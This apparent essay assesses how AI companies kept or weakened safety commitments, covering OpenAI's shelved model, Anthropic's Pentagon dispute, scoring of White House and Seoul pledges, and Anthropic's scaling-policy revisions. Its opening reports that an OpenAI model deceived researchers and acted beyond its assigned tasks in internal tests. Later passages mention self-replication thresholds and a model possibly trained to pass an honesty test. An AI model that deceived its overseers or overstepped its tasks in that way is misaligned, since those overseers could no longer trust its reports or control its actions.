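OpenAI's clearest sacrifice came on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, it had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

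OpenAI gave up the use of an expensive model and some weeks of advantage over competitors. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two companion models the week before, so its customers already had something new to buy. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, especially for businesses that want to leave it working alone. OpenAI might have shelved it for that reason even if its leaders had cared only about money. The announcement also came at a good time for the company's reputation, as OpenAI was recovering from the Hugging Face break-in and its president signed the Joint Commitment the next day. The safety reason may still be true, but these other possible motives make the decision weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

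An earlier, less publicised decision may have been a greater sacrifice. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its security. It paused for longer some larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It restarted a large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Pausing training can delay every later model, whereas a lab that shelves a finished model can keep developing the next one.

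No outside body ordered either step. OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee could have halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is part of OpenAI. European officials could by then enforce the EU's rules, but those rules set no clear limit on faults like these, so a violation would have been hard to prove. Judging by the June export controls, the US government might have found a way to block the model if OpenAI had told officials what its tests had found.

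### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of the three, because an opponent imposed the penalty and Anthropic could not control its size. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and when Anthropic held to its position, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

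The contract was worth only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic far more, because it gives other defence contractors a reason to avoid Claude. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

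The Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, and the refusal probably pleased many of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire. But its leaders could hardly have counted on these gains outweighing the harm from a fight with the federal government.

Congress could have forbidden the military to use AI in these ways, and Anthropic would then not have needed to refuse. Instead, the executive branch punished the company for refusing. Anyone who proposes to replace leaders' judgement with government control has to consider that the government may sometimes be less cautious than the lab.

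The case is also awkward for Anthropic's admirers, because voters elected the government and not Dario Amodei. People who welcome a lab's refusal to help with surveillance might not welcome its refusal to support a military operation they favoured. By Pettit's test, a company that decides what an elected government may do with a powerful technology exercises power the public cannot contest, even when it does so to protect the public from surveillance.

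### Relief without protection

Just Security accepted that Anthropic's handling of Mythos appeared reasonable but still found it alarming. It said people felt "relieved—rather than protected", because a single company had decided alone whether to expose the world's software to attack. It argued that democratic societies should not have to rely on corporate leaders' moral restraint when hospitals, power grids and elections are at stake. The next lab to build such a model might release it quickly, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), after which nobody could withdraw it.

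Events that summer gave this worry some support. On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both may have been right, since their models and recent incidents differed, but each company judged its own case while preparing to go public. A lab that holds back alone may also give the lead to a less careful rival.

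Examples of restraint can also mislead because companies have a strong incentive to publicise the models they hold back and little incentive to publicise those they released despite serious doubts. Three admirable decisions are therefore weak evidence of how often leaders decide well.

Just Security proposed letting regulators test a model before its general release and pause it if it crossed a threshold set in advance. Defenders of discretion can object that this again requires foresight, since few legislators in 2024 would have set a threshold that fitted Mythos. The proposal partly avoids this problem by basing the threshold on the harm a model could cause instead of how the developer built it. SB 53, for example, uses 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Officials would still need discretion to judge whether a particular model could do that much harm, but they would not own shares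 in the company.

### Trusting today's leaders and binding tomorrow's

Some lab employees trust their current leaders but still want a binding check. One Anthropic employee has argued publicly that the company needs a legally and practically binding mechanism to keep its priorities from shifting towards shareholders over time, as the stakes rise and the leadership changes. The same employee has also listed events that would be grounds for quitting, including serious or deliberate violations of the company's safety policy.

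Arithmetic shows why this position is consistent. Suppose an employee is 95% confident that the present leader would never knowingly release a dangerous model, but only 60% confident about an unknown successor. A check that would stop 70% of such releases lowers the risk from 5% to 1.5% under the present leader, and from 40% to 12% under the successor. Trust in the present leader makes the check less valuable today but hardly affects its value later. And a company has to create the check while a trustworthy leader is in charge, because an untrustworthy successor would not want to.

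A leader who asks for the constraint also avoids most of the harm that control does by signaling distrust, since nobody imposed it. The main risk is that the check may be mistaken, or that its enforcers may do harm of their own. But a binding check need not be permanent, since a company could let its leader and an independent body amend it together.

Trust in a leader can even strengthen a check. Staff loyalty to Altman helped undo his dismissal in 2023, and any popular chief executive could benefit from similar loyalty. A critic of Anthropic's governance has suggested that Amodei tell his employees now that he would not manoeuvre against a board that tried to remove him, and that they should not help anyone who manoeuvred against it. No court could enforce such a statement, but employees who trusted him enough to threaten to resign on his behalf might remember it and hold back.

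## How stated commitments fared across the industry

Measuring how often AI companies keep their promises requires a list compiled before anyone knew which promises would be kept. The Biden White House produced one in July 2023, when it persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

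### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. The eight commitments were to:

- test models by attacking them before release
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
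- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to society's greatest problems

Much of the commitments' wording was too vague to judge directly. One commitment, for example, included "protecting children" without defining what would count. Wang and colleagues therefore split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote criteria for each. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence.

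The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Across three indicators, the 16 companies earned eight of 48 available points, and eleven companies earned none. These scores don't mean that most weights were unprotected, since companies have good reason to keep security details secret and some signatories hardly trained models at all. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone break in.

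The best result overstates how well companies did. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produced either and so had nothing to mark. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

A point in this study shows only that a company published evidence of doing something, not that it did it well or because of the promise. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have good reason to do anyway as advertising. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A missing point is ambiguous too, because only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven without publishing evidence could have scored very badly.

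I put more weight on the differences between indicators than on the average. Every company had joined some forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Companies did best on promises that cost little or already suited their interests. Rewards for finding flaws are also cheap, though, so cost cannot be the whole explanation.

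The scores stop at the end of 2024, before much of the growth in the companies' value. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had successfully shared information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities under an agreement they had signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Forum gave no details of which companies had shared what. The companies seem to have kept their promise to share information, but the evidence comes from the industry's own association.

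### What came of the Seoul commitments

The next large set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was more demanding. The British government published it on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies signed up, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds of intolerable risk and explains what the company will do if a model reaches them. The strongest clause, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

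The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models. IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what was promised, and the other six had published nothing. Two of those six, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

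60% of the companies had published a framework, which is the part of the promise that is easiest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was only 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%.

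A young industry can be expected to score low against aviation, so comparing the companies with what their own competitors had already promised is more telling. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who decides and who audits, and where other industries have had working models for decades.

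Some frameworks also became weaker. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from the two companies that revised theirs during most of the study:

- xAI's February 2025 draft included outside testing of its safeguards. The August version kept no such commitment, and "would" had become "may" in many places. A promise to notify the police immediately of certain threats became a statement that xAI may notify them.
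- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its rate in 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure. It also replaced three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models.

Neither company explained these changes. Stelling and colleagues added that a company can simplify its public document while tightening what it does internally. Some of Google DeepMind's changes also strengthened its framework by extending it to manipulation and to models that pursue aims of their own.

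The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's promise was the best known. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI, and several of its seven reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Its grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic down to F, therefore deserve some caution. The finding about pause promises is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. None of the four companies appears to have withdrawn its signature from the Seoul text, which includes a promise not to develop or deploy models that are too dangerous, but they have changed the policies that were supposed to carry out that promise.

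### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 reorganisation, which gave investors ordinary shares and the nonprofit about 26% of the company.

The effect depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps would have limited investors and staff to $2 trillion in total.

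| OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The change that removed OpenAI's profit cap leaves the nonprofit better off if the company is moderately successful, but much worse off if it is spectacularly successful. The nonprofit also received a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years, which would reduce that loss. The founders wrote the cap for the case where one company might capture much of the world's income. Investors gave up almost nothing by accepting it in 2019, because that outcome seemed remote.

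Altman said in May 2025 that a profit cap had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many. Competition does make profits large enough to reach the cap less likely, but if they had become unlikely, investors would have had little reason to care about the cap, because it would rarely have reduced their returns. However, SoftBank, the lead investor in OpenAI's 2025 funding round, could cut its commitment if OpenAI failed to reorganise by the end of the year. This suggests that investors thought the old limits were worth removing, though it is not proof, because the reorganisation changed more than the cap.

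### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this problem over the next four years.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it later acquired. If it had secured 100 units by then, it owed the project 20 units over four years, or five a year. If it was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, five would be half of one percent. The pledge therefore shrank relative to OpenAI's total compute each time the company signed a contract for more chips.

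Even so, the team apparently didn't get the computing power it needed. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the amount it had promised.

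Altman restated the commitment that August, saying OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version was larger in that it was no longer tied to the computing power of July 2023, but much looser, since "safety efforts" can include work that any seller of a chatbot would have to do. The original four-year period runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still supply the original amount. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if it did, because OpenAI has not published how it divides its computing power between safety and everything else.

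### Stopping to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI feared a race that left no time for safety. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

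*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI but omits the Charter's promise to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, lists the promise among the things that survived in the final version of those plans. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new document does, however, replace the promise with a much vaguer statement that Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

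Altman also promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, but he did not say whether the old promise still holds.

Nobody has tested OpenAI's promise, and I doubt that anyone could make OpenAI act on it. OpenAI would first have to agree that a competitor was close to AGI, had the right values and was careful enough. Each of these is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI can deny any of them. The closest the promise came to a test was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, but the board was responding to a leadership crisis.

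OpenAI has changed other statements of its purpose more openly. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had altered the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest filing no longer mentions safety. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The change matters less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI still mentions safety when it describes its mission elsewhere and the wording in a tax filing does not restrain anyone.

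### Adjusting to riskier rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy under the Seoul commitments. The clause lets OpenAI weaken its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, acknowledge the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

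The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, a company that withholds it protects nobody and loses customers. This can be right. For example, a model adds little danger by giving instructions that anyone can find with a search engine.

If several companies reason this way about each other, their safeguards can all fall toward the weakest. Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10, 8 and 6, and each may drop to just above the weakest. All three can end up at about 6. If a newcomer then arrives with safeguards of 3, they can drop to just above 3, while each truthfully reports that it is more careful than the weakest company. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

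OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, but it has relied on a generous reading of another part of the framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argued that this classification should have triggered safeguards against a model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the release.

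Promises to slow down now tend to depend on competitors slowing down too. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they did so only on the condition that other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Shared rules would remove the disadvantage of being careful alone, but until they exist, such proposals commit OpenAI to much less than its Charter did. The Charter asked OpenAI to give way to a competitor without waiting for anyone else to act.

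### Google's weapons pledge and late reports

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a post announcing the new principles, its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. On the same day, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that it planned to spend about $75 billion on capital investments that year, much of it on computing for AI.

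The pledge that Google's employees extracted contained no way of holding the company to it later. That problem remains even if one thinks Google's new position is better than the old one, and the war in Ukraine had changed many people's minds about defence work since 2018. Google was not alone. The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses and have since sought defence partnerships, though Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance even though this did it considerable harm.

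Google's safety reports are a smaller matter, but they bear more directly on the White House commitments, which included publishing reports on significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and about three weeks later published a short model card summarizing the model's abilities and safety tests. Google said the first release had been experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

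Something similar happened a year later, on 12 February 2026, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the old evaluations applied, and later said Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that users had spent seven days with an unannounced frontier model. Google may well have run the tests it described, but a report that comes out after a launch is too late to help anyone who might have objected to the launch.

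### xAI's legal form and its honesty limit

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by 9 May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. Later that month xAI raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation. It gave no public reason for the change, which went largely unnoticed until CNBC found it in state records in August 2025.

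Benefit corporation status had probably restrained xAI as little as Delaware's version restrains a careful board, so losing it matters little for safety. The loss is more useful for showing how long a company's dropped public commitment can go unnoticed by the public, which in this case was 15 months.

xAI's record on its Seoul promise is easier to judge, because its framework contained a number. After a draft in February 2025 that Gallagher described as largely placeholders, it published a fuller version in August, six months late. Under this version xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they do not believe. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

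A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have trained it to be more honest because of the limit, in which case the framework did some good, or it may have trained it to pass the test. A published number lets readers see both possibilities, which a promise to keep risk "acceptable" does not.

### The commitments side by side

The stake in the table is the company's valuation around the time of the change, unless it says otherwise.

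| Date | Promise | Who could change it | Commercial stake | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI: stop competing with a careful project that nears AGI first, and assist it | OpenAI's board, under the eye of state officials | $852 billion when the 2026 principles left it out | Untested | None for the omission |
| 2018 | Google: no AI for weapons | Google's leaders | $75 billion of planned spending in 2025 | Dropped in 2025 | Global competition; democracies should lead |
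| 2019 | OpenAI: first investors limited to 100 times their money | OpenAI's board and investors, subject to state review | About $500 billion | Dropped in 2025 | Many companies now pursue AGI |
| 2023 | xAI: benefit corporation | xAI's owners | $24 billion | Dropped by May 2024 | None |
| 2023 | OpenAI: 20% of computing power "secured to date" for superalignment | OpenAI's leaders | About $80 billion | Weakened in 2024; hard to verify | Safety work belongs across the company |
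| 2023 | Google: publish reports on significant new models | Google's leaders | As above, $75 billion of spending | Weakened: reports came late | The release was experimental |
| 2023 | Frontier Model Forum members: share information on risks | The members | Not applicable | Kept, by the Forum's account | Not applicable |
| 2024 | xAI: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | xAI's leaders | Not applicable | Kept six months late, then narrowly read | The limit did not cover coding models |
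| 2025 | OpenAI: lower safeguards only if a rival's release changes the risks | OpenAI's leaders | About $300 billion when it added the clause | Untested | One company's restraint may not reduce the risk |
| 2025 | OpenAI's nonprofit: appoint a director who does not sit on the company's board within a year | Not OpenAI alone, since it had agreed this with California | $852 billion in March 2026 | Kept in September 2026 | Not applicable |

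### Which promises get noticed

Most of these cases are here because people argued about them, so counting the rows doesn't show that AI companies break most of their promises. Kept promises, such as Microsoft's continued reward scheme for people who find flaws, rarely prompt articles. If a company makes 100 promises and breaks ten, and journalists write about eight of the broken ones and five of the 90 it kept, then 62% of the stories will be about broken promises even though the company broke only 10% of them.

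There is also a bias in the other direction, because breaches that nobody can see go unreported. Journalists needed sources inside OpenAI to learn about the superalignment team's computing power, and xAI's change of legal form sat in a public register for more than a year before journalists reported it. The White House and Seoul lists avoid the first bias because the promises were public before the results were known. Their figures of 53% and 60% are far from showing general dishonesty, but they are also far too low to reassure the public. The two figures measure different things, and each counts whether a company published something, so neither is an estimate of how often companies keep their most important promises.

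The table also cannot show by itself that money caused the changes. The stakes were high in nearly every case, but they rose throughout these years, so they would have been high even if companies had changed their promises at random. A fair test would require similar companies whose stakes did not grow, and there are no such companies at the frontier.

### Information, competition and law

The most charitable explanation for loosened promises is that companies learned something, but this does not explain the pattern very well. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing, a worry he now calls misplaced. Yet learning ought to tighten promises about as often as it loosens them, particularly during years when models became able to break into computer systems. Some promises did tighten. Google DeepMind added new risks to its framework, and Meta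 added provisions on loss of control. But the pause promises, which would be the hardest to keep, loosened at all four companies the institute examined for them.

Competition better explains why companies weakened their commitments, and it is the reason they usually give. It accounts for OpenAI's escape clause and Google's allowance for small additional risks. It is also a convenient reason, because it is always partly true. Removing a cap on investors' returns helps a company raise money to compete with well-funded rivals, but it also makes the investors richer. To distinguish competitive pressure from self-interest, one would have to see a company restore a promise once it had a comfortable lead, or keep an expensive one while behind.

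Law has both strengthened and weakened companies' stated commitments. The White House commitments were to last only until regulations covered the same issues, so a company could in principle let one lapse without breaking it. As American and European deadlines approached, several companies published fuller frameworks. But California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. xAI's switch from "would" to "may" came in August 2025, the month the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect. The timing is consistent with a legal motive, but xAI has never explained the change, and other motives are just as plausible.

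OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general, who had legal authority over its nonprofit, to appoint a nonprofit director within a year who did not also sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Mistral and Z.ai had also promised a specific act by a specific date when they signed the Seoul commitments, but nobody was in a position to penalise them, and more than a year after the deadline they had not done it.

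*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard marking the agreement's first anniversary, said OpenAI did the bare minimum in making the appointment and suggested that the timing had more to do with the uproar over the Hugging Face break-in. Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit still sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control.

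## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to develop AI more carefully. In September 2023 their company, Anthropic, became the first lab to publish a policy promising to stop if it could not proceed safely. It withdrew the promise 29 months later. If sincere leaders can keep an expensive promise that nobody else can enforce, one would most expect to see it at Anthropic.

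### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Models at level 2, which included Claude at the time, showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A level 3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic said that before training a level 3 model, it would make its systems secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it would have experts try to misuse the model.

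Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back new ones, if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety rules for their level. It expected the level 3 rules to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic allowed itself one exception. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic presented the pledge as its own and not as an offer to others. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and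 called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### Looser rules around the same pledge

Anthropic kept the pledge through three revisions in 2024 and 2025 while it relaxed several of the rules that gave the pledge its content.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. If a model showed an early ability to copy itself, Anthropic would now do more testing instead of automatically having to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not fully complied with the first version of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used tests in one area that were not designed to establish the promised safety margin. These lapses were minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting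 them. But it responded partly by changing the rules, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

The same revision widened the exception for emergencies. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. To do so, Anthropic would have to believe that its own models added little risk, acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

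In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. It activated the level 3 safeguards later that month.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself that May as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. By then Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the replacement, had been arguing for it inside the company for three months. The replacement was still only a proposal, but readers of the May version could not have known that the person responsible for improving the policy thought its central promise was a mistake.

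### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing level 3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever competitors did. It removed:

- the commitment to pause training or delay release if it lacked adequate safeguards
- the requirement to protect future, more capable models against theft by governments, which became a recommendation for the whole industry
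- a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, along with the duty to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels
- nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of threats, as well as cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without any fixed threshold.

Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for the last of these changes. Six weeks later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose main danger was its skill at cyberattacks.

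### What replaced it

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, such as finding unconventional ways to protect models from the best-equipped attackers. It says it will grade itself on these public goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers the more dangerous models it uses internally as well as those it sells. In each report, the company has to estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it.

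Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must publicly review a Risk Report, but only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It said in February that none of its models required a review yet, though it was running trial reviews.

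The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and Anthropic's trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models matter less because of rivals' models.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, but those circumstances depend on its competitors. The table compares its old and new duties if it develops such a model without adequate safeguards.

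| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly far ahead | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic is slightly ahead of less careful rivals | Stop, unless a rival is about to reach the same point | No duty to delay |
| A less careful rival is already there | May continue if it adds little risk, but must acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation | No duty to delay, but must explain its decision and its lobbying in a Risk Report |
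| All rivals at this level have strong safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches its rivals |

Anthropic used to need a reason to continue without the safeguards. Now it has to stop only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon catch up, or "strong evidence" that all its rivals at the frontier are careful. Labs keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have either kind of evidence.

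The board consults the trust before approving changes to the policy but does not need the trust's consent. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the board approved this change only shortly before publication.

### The revisions since February

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy four times. In early April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. Later that month it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers. This strengthened the policy more than any other revision so far, because it gives people other than the executives a power that does not depend on how capable the models are.

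Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, restricted access to some information. Anthropic previously had to show its full Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff get a version with a few deletions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of the material. It also promised to disclose every deletion from the public version.

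The July version also redefined "highly capable" for the second time in about three months. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. If growth in computing and better algorithms normally improved AI ninefold a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

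But suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI systems doing research, and they kept it at ninefold. AI would again have doubled the speed of progress, since two years of threefold improvement make ninefold, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic chose this threshold because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not the continuation of an existing trend. That aim is sensible, but the threshold would allow Anthropic's research to depend heavily on AI without triggering a mandatory review or a duty to delay.

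### Anthropic's reasons

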